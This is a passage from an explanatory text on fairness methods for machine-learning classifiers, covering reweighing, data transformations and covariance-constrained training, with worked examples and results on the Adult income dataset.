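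Kamiran and Calders found a related difference between stable learners, which change little when the training data changes slightly, and unstable ones. They applied massaging before training nearest-neighbour classifiers with 1 to 19 neighbours, and both the gap and the accuracy rose with the number of neighbours. A classifier with one neighbour copies a single label, so relabelling one person can change a prediction, whereas with 19 neighbours the majority label has to change. They therefore recommended unstable learners, such as decision trees, when a small gap matters most, and stable ones when accuracy matters more.

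### Tests with current learners

Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, compared reweighing and both sampling methods on 32,561 rows of Adult, keeping a quarter for testing. For the methods, they cite *fairmodels* (2021), a software package that follows Kamiran and Calders's descriptions. They trained logistic regression, a random forest (which averages 100 decision trees) and gradient boosting (which builds small trees one after another, each correcting earlier errors). The table shows the women's positive rate divided by the men's.

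| Learner | Untreated | Reweighing | Uniform sampling | Preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.12 |
| Random forest | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.07 |

Reweighing raised the ratio considerably but left it well short of the four-fifths rule with every learner. Preferential sampling satisfied the rule with all three, and with two of them women had a higher positive rate than men. Preferential sampling also did better than reweighing in the original experiment. Cavus and Yardimci don't report accuracy, so it's unclear how the better ratios affected it. After preferential sampling, the classifiers also correctly identified high-earning women 1.6 to 1.8 times as often as high-earning men, a large departure from equal opportunity despite the near-parity in positive rates.

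Reweighing itself seems to lose very little accuracy. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) reports results for 100 boosted decision stumps (trees with a single test each). Over ten random splits of Adult, reweighing lowered average accuracy from 85.4% to 85.3%, less than the usual variation between splits. The equal-opportunity gap fell from 18.5 to 11.5 points, with a standard deviation of more than 3 points in both cases.

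Ionescu and colleagues also found almost no loss of accuracy in simulations with six kinds of classifier. When the base rates of the two simulated groups differed, reweighing roughly halved the parity gap of a logistic regression, for instance from 4.1 to 2.1 points, and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points with every classifier. But the gaps were small to begin with, and only 7% to 14% of each group was in the positive class, so accuracy could fall more on a dataset like Adult.

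Most tests use a single threshold of 0.5. In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) instead tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 for a logistic regression on Adult. Reweighing brought the parity gap closer to zero over most of this range. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of high and low earners classified correctly, stayed about the same. A measure based on equalised odds still fluctuated with the threshold.

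The newer results don't support a general rule that reweighing works better with trees. In Cavus and Yardimci's test, reweighing raised the ratio most for logistic regression. In the simulations, it also had a larger effect on the share of positives missed by logistic regression and a neural network than on the share missed by tree-based models. Kamiran and Calders's controlled experiment on stability used massaging, which changes the labels of borderline cases, so its result may not apply to reweighing, which changes only weights.

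Sohn and colleagues compared reweighing with newer pre-processing methods, including their own, on Adult and two other census datasets. Reweighing did well with gradient boosting, but the newer methods beat it with the other four learners: a random forest, a support vector machine, nearest neighbours and a neural network. They also point out that reweighing doesn't let users control the level of fairness. The formula gives one set of weights, so users can't trade more accuracy for a smaller gap.

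Other weights can balance the training data just as well but give worse predictions. *IFFair* (2025) reports a test on Adult that weighted each person in inverse proportion to the number of people with the same sex and label. This gives all four combinations of sex and label the same total weight, so the weighted base rate is 50% for both sexes. A neural network trained with these weights had a parity gap of 20.2 points and an accuracy of 80.3%, compared with 19.3 points and 84.2% without weights.

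The threshold calculation suggests why. For a logistic regression that includes sex, these weights would be equivalent to thresholds of 0.11 for women and 0.31 for men, which are the two base rates. Both sexes would get many more positive predictions, and the men's rate could rise as much as the women's. Kamiran and Calders's formula avoids this by keeping the overall base rate at 24.8%, which raises the threshold for men.

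Weights can also be tailored to the learner. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best candidates found so far, to search for one weight per combination of sensitive attributes and label. Each run trained random forests with 1,000 candidate sets of weights. The study used eleven datasets, not including Adult, and scored each method by how much of the accuracy-parity chart its Pareto frontier dominated. The evolved weights scored significantly better than both Kamiran and Calders's weights and equal weights on ten datasets. Kamiran and Calders's weights were not significantly better than equal ones.

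This comparison favours the search. A method scores higher if its results cover a wider range of trade-offs, and the formula produces only one set of weights, which Saini and colleagues ran with 1,000 random seeds. They also drew the frontiers from results on the test data, which helps the method with more varied candidates. The evolved weights' higher scores therefore don't show how much more accurate a model trained with them would be at the same parity gap.

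## Can the training data be transformed so that any classifier trained on it is fair?

Reweighing changes how much each person counts in training but not their attributes, so a classifier can still favour men by favouring people who work long hours or are married. Other pre-processing methods change the attributes themselves so that they reveal less about a person's sex. If the transformed attributes are statistically independent of sex, every combination of them is equally common among men and women. Any classifier that uses only those attributes must then give both groups the same positive rate, whatever algorithm produced it and whatever it predicts.

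A data owner could therefore guarantee parity without knowing how others will use the data. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) describes an impartial party that transforms the data and a vendor who may use only the result. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues) also considers third parties with unknown objectives.

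The guarantee has two practical conditions. The vendor must not add other data that reveals sex, and each new person's data must go through the same transformation before the classifier makes a decision about them. All four methods described below need the person's sex for that transformation, so the system as a whole is not attribute-blind even though the classifier is.

### When the data still reveal something about sex

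Real transformations rarely achieve exact independence, so it matters how large a parity gap the remaining dependence allows. Any classifier with a gap can double as a way to guess sex: guess "man" after a positive prediction and "woman" after a negative one. The baseline network of Han and colleagues predicts high income for about 25% of men and 8% of women, so this guess is wrong for 75% of men and 8% of women. The average of the two, called the balanced error rate, is 41.5%. A coin toss would score 50%. In general:

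parity gap = 1 − 2 × (balanced error rate of the guess)

If the best possible predictor of sex from the transformed attributes has a balanced error rate of 45%, no classifier that uses only those attributes can have a demographic parity gap above 10 points.

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues proved a version of this for the four-fifths rule. If a classifier breaks the rule while accepting a share β of women, its decisions predict sex with a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8. So if sex can't be predicted from the data that accurately, no classifier accepting that share of women can break the rule. At β = 8% the threshold is 49%, which means sex must be almost impossible to predict. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* similarly bounds the parity gap of any decision algorithm, using mutual information to measure how much the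 transformed data reveal about sex.

These bounds depend on the best possible predictor of sex, but a tester can try only some predictors. A vendor with a stronger algorithm may find a pattern that the tester's algorithm missed.

### Aligning each attribute's distribution

Feldman and colleagues' transformation, now known as the disparate impact remover, works on one numerical attribute at a time. It finds each person's percentile among people of the same sex, looks up the values at that percentile for men and for women, and replaces the person's value with the midpoint of the two.

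Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repair gives both groups an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's original average, so both get 625. The repair preserves the order of people within each sex, so a classifier can still prefer the stronger candidates. It doesn't change the labels.

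A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls the degree of repair:

new value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

At λ = 0.5, the man's score becomes 562.5 and the woman's 687.5.

Aligning attributes separately does not make them jointly independent of sex. Suppose half of each sex is highly educated and half works long hours, so neither attribute needs repair. Suppose also that the highly educated men are the ones who work long hours, while the highly educated women are the ones who don't. A classifier that accepts only highly educated people who work long hours would then accept half the men and no women. The proof that a full repair removes all trace of sex covers only a single attribute.

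Feldman and colleagues tested the method on Adult after dropping every attribute whose categories have no natural order, because the method can't rank them. This removed occupation, marital status and relationship to the household, which are among the strongest clues to sex. They repaired the remaining attributes to different degrees and trained a support vector machine. Full repair raised the ratio of positive rates, initially below four-fifths, enough to satisfy the rule. Balanced accuracy fell from about 74% to 72%. Always predicting "low income" scores 50% on this measure, so the classifier lost about a twelfth of its advantage over that baseline.

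Repair can reduce accuracy much more on other datasets. On German credit data, with age as the sensitive attribute, full repair reduced balanced accuracy from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing. The small loss measured on Adult also excludes any accuracy lost by dropping columns. Repairing Adult for race and sex together reduced accuracy about as much as the more damaging of the two separate repairs.

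### Replacing people with prototypes

Zemel and colleagues' method, learned fair representations, describes each person by their similarity to a small set of prototypes. A prototype is a point in the same space as the people, like an invented person with a particular age, education and so on. The method assigns person x to prototype k with probability

P(k | x) = e^(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j e^(−d(x, v_j))

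where v_k is the prototype's position and d is a weighted squared distance, with separate weights for men and women. Each prototype also has a number w_k between 0 and 1, its own estimate of the chance of high income. A person's score is the average of these numbers, weighted by the person's assignment probabilities.

Training chooses the prototypes, their estimates and the distance weights to minimise a loss with three terms, A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y:

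- L_z adds up, over all prototypes, the absolute difference between men's and women's average probability of assignment. It is zero when both groups use every prototype equally.
- L_x is the squared error in reconstructing people's original attributes from the prototypes, so it penalises lost information.
- L_y is the usual penalty for scores that are far from the true labels.

The three constants A set the balance between parity, information and accuracy. When L_z is zero, men and women have the same average score, because each group's average is the same weighted sum of the w_k.

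Equal average scores don't guarantee equal positive rates. Suppose there are two prototypes with estimates of 1 and 0, and every man has a probability of 0.5 for each. Half the women belong entirely to the first prototype and half to the second. L_z is zero and both groups average 0.5, but at a threshold of 0.7 half the women get a positive prediction and no men do. Any classifier would satisfy exact parity if each person were randomly assigned to one prototype and the vendor saw only that prototype. Seeing the assignment probabilities gives the vendor more information, some of which may depend on sex.

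On Adult, with 45,222 people, Zemel and colleagues compared their method with plain logistic regression, logistic regression with a fairness penalty, and massaging with naive Bayes. In their charts, their method has very low discrimination and fairly high accuracy, though massaging also did quite well on this dataset. They measured discrimination as the difference in average predictions, which their formulas define as scores, so the measure has the limitation just described. On the test data, men's and women's average probabilities of being assigned to any given prototype differed by at most 0.27 percentage points.

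They also tested whether the representation would work for a task it was not built for. They removed age from the inputs, learned the representation with income as the label, and trained a linear model on it to predict age. Compared with a model trained on the original attributes, accuracy fell by less than 7%, and the difference between men's and women's average predictions fell by more than 97%. This supports reusing transformed data, but the test covered only one extra task and a linear model.

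### Finding the smallest change by optimisation

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, treat the transformation itself as the unknown. For every combination of sex, attributes and label, they look for the probabilities of changing it into each other combination of attributes and label. Sex stays as it is. The best set of probabilities keeps the overall distribution of attributes and labels as close as possible to the original, subject to two limits:

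- **Discrimination:** for each label, the ratio of one group's share to the other's must be within ε of 1.
- **Distortion:** for every original combination, the expected size of the change must not exceed a set amount.

The second limit is essential because without it the optimiser could replace each person's record with a random draw from the whole population. This would remove all discrimination and preserve the distribution perfectly, but each new record would be unrelated to the person it replaced.

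Under mild conditions on the distance measures, finding the transformation is a convex programme, so standard software can solve it without getting stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The transformation is random, so two women with identical attributes may get different transformed attributes and therefore different decisions.

On the Adult dataset, Calmon and colleagues used records of 32,561 people and only two attributes besides sex: age in decades and education in years. They allowed the mapping to lower a person's income label with probability at most 10% and to shift age by a decade with probability at most 5%. They ruled out larger age shifts, any reduction in education, and any increase in education of more than a year. With ε set to 0.05 or 0.1, they trained logistic regression and a random forest in five-fold cross-validation. They measured predictive performance by the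 AUC, the chance that a random high earner gets a higher score than a random low earner.

Deleting sex alone reduced discrimination significantly. It had not done so in Kamiran and Calders's test, probably because the full set of attributes reveals much more about sex than age and education do. The transformation brought discrimination closer to the target, with some loss of AUC. Learned fair representations with the recommended settings reduced discrimination only slightly. Other settings could reduce it more, with a large loss of AUC, so Calmon and colleagues did not claim that their method was better overall.

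The preprint *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017) describes whose labels changed when its method balanced four groups defined by race and sex. At ε = 0.15, the method moved only about 0.7% of the overall distribution. It raised the share of high-income labels most among educated older women and younger women with eight years of education, and lowered the share among men by much less.

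The method makes the new labels nearly independent of sex, but not the new attributes, so it can't guarantee parity for every classifier. A classifier that uses sex and accurately reproduces the probabilities of the new labels will have nearly equal average scores for men and women. A classifier that can't use sex learns one relationship between attributes and labels for everyone, so any remaining difference in attributes between men and women can lead to a gap in their average scores. Calmon and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds without sex as an input if the new label depends on sex only through the new attributes, but adding that requirement makes the optimization problem non-convex.

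Even then, the guarantee is exact only if the data used to build the mapping match the population. With a sample of n people, the extra discrimination shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), so quadrupling the data roughly halves it. It also grows with the number of possible combinations of attribute values, which is multiplied by ten when an attribute with ten values is added. With all of Adult's attributes, most combinations would have few people or none, so the method would first have to merge categories or drop columns.

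### A benchmark of the transformed labels

Oldfield and colleagues applied all three methods and reweighing to the 48,842 rows of Adult. The table shows the labels after each transformation, before anyone trains a classifier.

| | High-income labels | Women's rate / men's rate | Gap in labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 11,687 | 0.36 | 19.5 |
| Reweighing | 11,687 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
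| Disparate impact remover | 11,687 | 0.36 | 19.5 |
| Optimised pre-processing | 12,330 | 0.82 | 5.0 |
| Learned representations | 4,664 | 0.60 | 4.3 |

They concluded that the impact remover has little effect by itself, but this measurement can't support that conclusion. The method changes the attributes but not the labels, so its row has to match the original. Any effect would appear only in the predictions of a classifier trained on the repaired attributes, as it did in Feldman and colleagues' experiment.

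Learned representations achieved a small gap between men and women mostly by removing high-income labels. The figures imply that about 6% of women and 11% of men had a high-income label afterwards, a ratio well below four-fifths. A table by Oldfield and colleagues shows that the number of positive labels in Adult fell to 40% of the original, although their text says the method often removed all of them and gives Adult as an example. The changes were more extreme in other datasets. Only 161 of 2,795 positive labels remained in COMPAS, while all 1,000 people in the German credit data ended up with positive labels. Optimised pre-processing did better on Adult, where it just satisfied the four-fifths rule and kept the number of high earners similar to the original.

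The published accuracy results for Adult cover only the original and reweighed data, so the benchmark doesn't show how much accuracy a classifier would lose with any of the three transformations.

### Tailoring the transformation to the prediction task

Making every attribute independent of sex may remove more information than parity requires. If a dataset included height, for example, a transformation meant to work for any classifier would have to remove the link between height and sex, even if no income classifier would use height. Sohn and colleagues formalise this with the maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any function of one set of variables can have with any function of another. It is zero only if the two sets are independent. A classifier's predictions are a function of the attributes, so their maximal correlation with sex can't exceed the attributes' own, and it may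 be much lower.

Their method therefore penalises only the dependence between predictions and sex. It trains one neural network to transform the data and another to predict the label from the transformed data. The first network minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for the correlation between the predictions and sex, with limits on how much it may change the attributes and labels. A third network estimates this correlation during training.

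The transformed attributes may still reveal sex, so the guarantee for other people's classifiers is weaker. Sohn and colleagues prove that the improvement carries over to a vendor's classifier if the network used to build the transformation is flexible enough to represent that classifier, the two make similar predictions, and a small change in a person's attributes has only a limited effect on the output. Tree-based models can break the last condition, because crossing a single cut-off may change the prediction abruptly. In the experiments, leaving out gradient boosting generally made results more consistent across the remaining classifiers.

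A transformation that makes one classifier fairer can fail to help another, as Sohn and colleagues found in an experiment on photographs of faces. The classifiers had to recognise blond hair with similar error rates for men and women. The researchers compared their method with an earlier one, FAAP, which adjusts images to suit one fixed classifier. Both methods made the original classifier fairer. When the researchers trained a smaller network on the transformed images, their method still reduced the network's departure from equalised odds, from 0.34 to about 0.11, but FAAP brought no meaningful improvement.

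Sohn and colleagues compared their pre-processing method with others on the Adult dataset. Without any transformation, AUC ranged from 0.86 for nearest neighbours to 0.93 for gradient boosting. Their method generally balanced AUC and parity slightly better than the other pre-processing methods. Methods that build fairness into the classifier's training did slightly better still, which the researchers expected because such methods can optimise the final decisions directly.

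## How does a covariance constraint make a linear classifier fairer?

Unlike pre-processing, in-processing changes the problem that the training algorithm solves. A widely used in-processing method by Zafar and colleagues applies to linear classifiers such as logistic regression. These predict high income when t is positive, where t is a weighted total of a person's features plus a constant called the intercept. Ordinary training picks the weights that best fit the labels, but this method allows only weights that give men and women similar values of t on average.

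### Why not constrain the positive rates themselves?

The simplest approach would be to minimise the training loss (the total penalty for scores that are far from the labels) while requiring the p%-rule to hold. The loss of a logistic regression is convex, so without the rule, a solver that keeps reducing the loss reaches the best solution. With a constraint, this remains true only if the constraint is also convex, meaning that the average of any two permitted sets of weights is also permitted.

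The p%-rule fails this test. Suppose two men have the values (3, −1) and (−1, 3) on two attributes, and two women have (1, −3) and (−3, 1). A classifier that uses only the first attribute accepts one man and one woman, and so does a classifier that uses only the second. Averaging their weights gives a classifier that adds the two attributes, and it accepts both men and neither woman.

The rule also gives a solver little guidance. A small change in the weights usually moves nobody across the decision boundary, so the positive rates stay the same and don't indicate which direction would improve them. The parity gap has the same two problems, as Zafar, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues (2015) note in *Learning Fair Classifiers*, an earlier version of the work. They preferred the ratio because a gap can look harmless when both rates are low. Rates of 1% and 3% differ by 2 points, but their ratio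 is 33%.

### Covariance as a substitute

Zafar and colleagues constrain the covariance between sex and the signed distance to the decision boundary. Let z be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and let z̄ be its average, which is the share of men. For N people:

covariance = (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) × t_i

The total t is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, and it grows with distance. (The exact distance is t divided by the length of the weight vector, but the method leaves out this division.) The same quantity can be written as:

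covariance = (men's share) × (women's share) × (men's average t − women's average t)

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that the covariance is proportional to the difference between the two groups' average totals. In Adult, the shares of men and women multiply to 0.219, so a covariance of 0.1 means the men's average total is 0.1 / 0.219 ≈ 0.46 higher than the women's.

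For a linear classifier, t is the sum of θ_j × x_j over all attributes j, where θ_j is the weight and x_j the person's value. Putting this into the definition and changing the order of the sums gives:

covariance = Σ_j θ_j × k_j

Here k_j is the covariance between sex and attribute j. It depends only on the data, so it is fixed before training starts. The covariance between sex and the classifier's score is therefore linear in the weights, and keeping it between −c and c adds two linear inequalities to the training problem, which stays convex.

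Suppose a dataset has two attributes: weekly hours, whose covariance with being a man is 0.2, and clerical work, whose covariance is −0.05. If c is zero, a weight of 1 on hours requires a weight of 4 on clerical work, because 0.2 − 4 × 0.05 = 0. Training can lower the weights on attributes that are more common among men, raise the weights on those more common among women, or do both, whichever increases the loss least. This may raise the scores of clerical workers even if clerical work doesn't make a high income more likely.

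### The constrained training problems

The logistic regression version is:

minimise −Σ log p(y_i | x_i, θ)
subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) θᵀx_i ≤ c

The first line is the usual loss, where p is the probability the model assigns to a person's true label y. The expression θᵀx is the total t in vector notation, including the intercept.

A support vector machine looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. With labels of +1 and −1, its version is:

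minimise ‖θ‖² + C Σ ξ_i
subject to y_i θᵀx_i ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every person,
and −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) θᵀx_i ≤ c

Each ξ measures how far a person falls short of a margin of 1 on the correct side of the boundary, and C sets how much weight these shortfalls get relative to the width of the margin. Support vector machines can also draw curved boundaries with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two people are. The covariance constraint then applies to weighted sums of kernel values, and the problem is still convex.

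Both versions use sex only in training, so the finished classifier is attribute-blind. For an attribute with several values, such as race, the user adds one constraint per value. To protect combined groups as well, such as black women, Zafar and colleagues suggest a constraint for each combination.

The bound c has no effect if it is at least as large as the unconstrained model's covariance. Lowering it below that level brings the two groups' average totals closer together and usually raises the loss. The ratio of positive rates that a given c produces depends on the data and the classifier, and no formula predicts it, so users have to try several values.

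Convexity guarantees that each solution is on the Pareto frontier of training loss and covariance, but not on that of accuracy and the parity gap, which are what users care about. For example, halving all the weights halves the covariance without changing any predictions. The loss penalizes this because it makes the scores less confident, but two models with the same covariance can still have different parity gaps.

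### Limiting the loss instead

The problem can also be turned round to find the smallest covariance for a permitted loss:

minimise |(1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) θᵀx_i|
subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) × L(θ*)

L(θ*) is the unconstrained model's loss, so γ = 0.1 allows a loss up to 10% higher. A logistic regression normally has only one set of weights with the lowest loss, so γ = 0 normally returns the unconstrained model, although Zafar and colleagues describe this setting as giving maximum fairness without reducing accuracy.

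This version is designed for the "business necessity" clause in US law on disparate impact. Under that clause, an employer can justify some difference in outcomes by its performance requirements, but must keep the difference as small as those requirements allow. The optimisation has the same structure but minimises covariance rather than the difference in outcomes, so solving it doesn't prove that an employer has met the legal standard.

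A stricter variant limits the loss for individuals and can guarantee that nobody in the favoured group loses a positive prediction. Zafar and colleagues saw a need for it when predicting which of a bank's 41,188 customers would subscribe to a term deposit. The original constraint closed the gap between customers aged 25 to 60 and everyone else solely by giving fewer positive predictions to the young and the old, but a bank may prefer finding new subscribers to losing existing ones.

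On the Adult dataset, limiting the classifier's overall loss moved men out of the positive class and women into it. When Zafar and colleagues required men who already had positive predictions to keep them, the classifier moved both men and women into the positive class, and was less accurate at the same ratio of women's to men's positive prediction rates.

### Tests on simulated data

Zafar and colleagues first generated two datasets of 4,000 people with two attributes each. About half the people were in the positive class. The datasets differed only in how closely the sensitive attribute correlated with the label.

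| Constraint | Accuracy, weaker correlation | Ratio of positive rates | Accuracy, stronger correlation | Ratio of positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 45% | 87% | 24% |
| Looser | 82% | 70% | 71% | 62% |
| Tighter | 74% | 98% | 60% | 99% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time, so near-parity removed 13 of the unconstrained model's 37 points of advantage over guessing in the first dataset, and 27 in the second. The constraint rotated the decision boundary away from the direction in which the groups differed. When the sensitive attribute follows the label closely, that direction is also the one that best predicts the label.

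Protecting the favoured group's positive predictions reduced accuracy further. With the stronger correlation, accuracy was only 53% at a ratio of 99%.

### Results on Adult

In the Adult experiment, Zafar and colleagues used the 45,222 complete rows. They split them at random five times into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and averaged the results. They compared their constrained models with preferential sampling and with a logistic regression by Kamishima and colleagues that penalises dependence between sex and the predictions.

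In the 2019 journal version of their work, Zafar and colleagues report that an unconstrained logistic regression was 84.6% accurate and predicted high income for 26% of men and 8% of women. An unconstrained support vector machine was 84.7% accurate and predicted high income for 25% of men and 8% of women.

Tightening the bound on the covariance steadily reduced the parity gap, and a covariance of about zero corresponded to a gap of about zero. This relationship was nearly the same in the training and test data, so the constraint also worked for people outside the training set. Most of the trade-off results appear only as curves. The accuracy axis for Adult runs from 79% to 85%, so no plotted result lost more than about 6 percentage points, and all of them beat the 75.2% accuracy of predicting low income for everyone.

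The constrained models did slightly better than the penalised regression on Adult and slightly worse on the bank data. The penalised regression had an advantage because it used the sensitive attribute when making decisions. Preferential sampling gave the worst trade-off of the methods tested.

Zafar and colleagues also trained a constrained logistic regression that could use sex as an input. It had 83.9% accuracy and a 9-point gap. Halving the original gap this way lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points, while random flips would lower it by at least 2 points according to Kamiran and Calders's formula. Setting separate thresholds for men and women did marginally better, with 84.0% accuracy and a 7-point gap.

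When race was the sensitive attribute, the constraint made positive rates nearly equal across all groups except "Other", with a modest loss of accuracy. The "Other" category contains only 353 people, too few to estimate the covariance well.

### Why did preferential sampling do so badly?

In the 2017 experiment, preferential sampling always left the women's positive rate below 80% of the men's. But it had almost closed the gap between the two rates in Kamiran and Calders's test with a seven-nearest-neighbour classifier.

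The two tests used different base learners. Preferential sampling adds or removes rows near the boundary, which directly changes a nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions there. Logistic regression fits one set of weights to all the data, so the rows elsewhere limit how far resampling shifts its boundary.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because preferential sampling raised the women's rate above the men's when Cavus and Yardimci combined it with logistic regression. The implementations may also differ. Zafar and colleagues describe training an initial classifier, moving or copying rows across its boundary until it gives equal positive rates, and then training the final classifier on the altered data. Kamiran and Calders instead calculated in advance how many rows each combination of sex and label should have. The poor result is therefore only weak evidence against preferential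 sampling in general, since it comes from one version of the method used with linear models.

### Extending the constraint to errors

The journal version adapts the covariance to differences in error rates. It replaces each person's total t with min(0, y × t), where y is the true label, +1 or −1. y × t is positive when the prediction is correct, so correct predictions count as zero and each wrong one counts according to its distance from the boundary. To equalise false positive rates, for example, the sum includes only people whose true label is negative.

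This constraint is no longer convex, but it can be written as the difference between two convex functions. Heuristic solvers handle such problems efficiently, but they may not find the best solution.

Zafar and colleagues tested the covariance constraint on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. An unconstrained logistic regression was 66.4% accurate at predicting reoffending. It wrongly flagged 35% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 17% of the white ones, and it missed 32% of the black defendants who did reoffend and 61% of the white ones. Constraining both error rates reduced the differences between the two groups to 2 and 3 percentage points and lowered accuracy to 65.4%. The constrained classifier could use race as an input.

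On data from police stops in New York, an unconstrained classifier predicted whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon with 75.1% accuracy. With constraints on both error rates, accuracy was 72.6% if the classifier could use race and 64.2% if it couldn't. The classifier that couldn't use race had slightly smaller differences in error rates, but it lost more than four times as much accuracy.

### Zero covariance is not parity

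The constraint makes the average total equal for men and women, but demographic parity depends on the share of each group with a total above zero. Suppose four men have totals of +1, +1, +1 and −3, and four women have −1, −1, −1 and +3. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero, but the classifier accepts 75% of the men and 25% of the women.

Zafar and colleagues give a similar example in which one woman far above the boundary cancels out five women just below it. The covariance is zero, but the positive rates are 50% for men and 17% for women. They point out that such outliers can harm any learning method and that users might remove them before training.

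A gap can remain even without outliers if the two groups' totals have different spreads. Suppose each sex's totals are normally distributed with an average of −1.5, but the standard deviation is 2 for men and 1.5 for women. About 22.7% of men and 15.9% of women then have a positive total. The covariance is zero, but the women's rate is only 70% of the men's. This might be why the model that could use sex still had a gap of 9 points, since a weight on sex can equalise the averages without changing either group's spread.

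Parity does not generally imply a covariance near zero, even in a large sample, although Zafar and colleagues state that it does. In the earlier example with two men and two women, the classifier that uses only the first attribute has exact parity, yet the men's average total is 1 and the women's is −1. Copying these four people a million times would change neither the parity nor the averages. A strict bound on the covariance can therefore exclude classifiers that already satisfy parity, and reduce accuracy for no benefit.

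*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) calls a constraint on averages "fairly weak" and adds one to make the spread of the classifier's weighted totals similar in both groups. The spread depends on products of weights, so the new constraint is not convex. A standard convex approximation to it had no consistent effect on fairness or accuracy.

### Replacing the total with a bounded function

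*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes the covariance constraint as a linear relaxation. The parity gap counts each person as 1 or 0, depending on the decision, and the relaxation replaces this number with the total t. Someone far from the boundary therefore counts much more than someone close to it, although each receives one decision.

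Yao and colleagues call the resulting discrepancy the "surrogate-fairness gap". The true parity gap equals the substitute measure plus this discrepancy, but the constraint limits only the substitute. The discrepancy can be large when t has no upper or lower limit, so they recommend a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns every total into a number between 0 and 1.

For the four men and four women above, the standard sigmoid, which logistic regression uses to compute scores, gives averages of 0.56 and 0.44. This is a difference of 12 points, whereas the covariance is zero and the true gap is 50 points. Multiplying the totals by 5 before applying the sigmoid makes the curve steeper and raises the measured difference to 49 points. However, a steep sigmoid is almost flat away from the boundary and the problem is no longer convex, so the original difficulties return in a milder form. In tests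 on three real datasets, Yao and colleagues' methods generally made predictions fairer and more stable than existing substitutes, at similar accuracy.

### When the constraint stops working

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) show in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that the linear constraint does not depend on the intercept. Changing the intercept adds the same amount to everyone's total, which leaves the difference between the averages unchanged. In the example with four men and four women, adding 2 to every total keeps the covariance at zero but changes the positive rates to 75% for men and 100% for women, so the classifier now favours women instead of men.

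The constraint can have almost no effect on complex models. One experiment used classifiers with a flexible kernel, trained on data from 1,000 people in the Adult dataset, and varied both the strictness of the constraint and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. A stricter constraint reduced the parity gap when regularisation was strong, but made no difference when regularisation was weak.

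One proposed explanation is that a complex model can change a few people's scores without much affecting anyone else's. It can equalise the groups' average scores by moving those people far from the decision boundary, while nearly all the predictions stay the same. A linear model has less freedom to do this, because changing a weight affects the score of everyone with that attribute.

Lohaus and colleagues then compared methods on six datasets, including Adult, with ten repetitions each. They set the linear constraint to zero and chose the other settings for accuracy alone. On Adult and on Dutch census data, the constraint worked reasonably well with linear models but failed with the flexible kernel. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it gave little or no improvement with either type of model.

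SearchFair adds a convex penalty for favouring one group and adjusts its strength. If the penalty is too weak, the originally favoured group stays ahead, and if it is too strong, the other group moves ahead. Under some technical conditions, the parity gap changes continuously in between, so some strength makes it zero. The algorithm finds that strength by repeatedly halving the range of strengths and measuring the actual gap at each step. In the paper that introduced it, SearchFair and a non-convex method by Cotter and colleagues were the only methods that reliably came close to parity.

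This parity was not very useful on Adult, because every method that achieved it gave nearly everyone the same prediction. Parity doesn't require this, since Zafar and colleagues' plotted results on Adult reach near-parity with at least 79% accuracy, also using attribute-blind models. The two studies used different models, training losses and amounts of data, so their accuracies are not directly comparable.

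Users can respond to these criticisms by measuring fairness directly instead of trusting the covariance. They can train models with many values of c, measure each one's parity gap on held-out data, and keep the most accurate model whose gap is small enough. Lohaus and colleagues tested selection procedures of this kind that also considered fairness when choosing the regularisation strength. These procedures tended to make the relaxed methods fairer, although SearchFair remained competitive on all the datasets.

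They object that it is then unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the fairness. This is a fair criticism of the constraint as a scientific explanation, but it matters less to someone who only needs a classifier with a small measured gap. A more serious practical limit is that tuning c can select only from the models the constraint produces. For a linear model on Adult, these models cover almost the whole range from the original gap to parity. For a flexible model on which c has no effect, they all have about the same gap, so the user has to simplify the model or use a different method.

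## Can the parity constraint itself be enforced on any kind of classifier?

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) constrain the positive rates directly instead of a substitute such as covariance. Their method works with any training algorithm that accepts weights. It runs the algorithm many times, changing the weights and sometimes the labels, and then combines the resulting classifiers. The method needs each person's sex during training, but not when making a decision about them.

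### Parity as linear constraints

Under demographic parity, each group's positive rate equals the overall rate. Agarwal and colleagues write this as two inequalities per group, with a small permitted slack ε:

- men's rate − overall rate ≤ ε, and overall rate − men's rate ≤ ε
- women's rate − overall rate ≤ ε, and overall rate − women's rate ≤ ε

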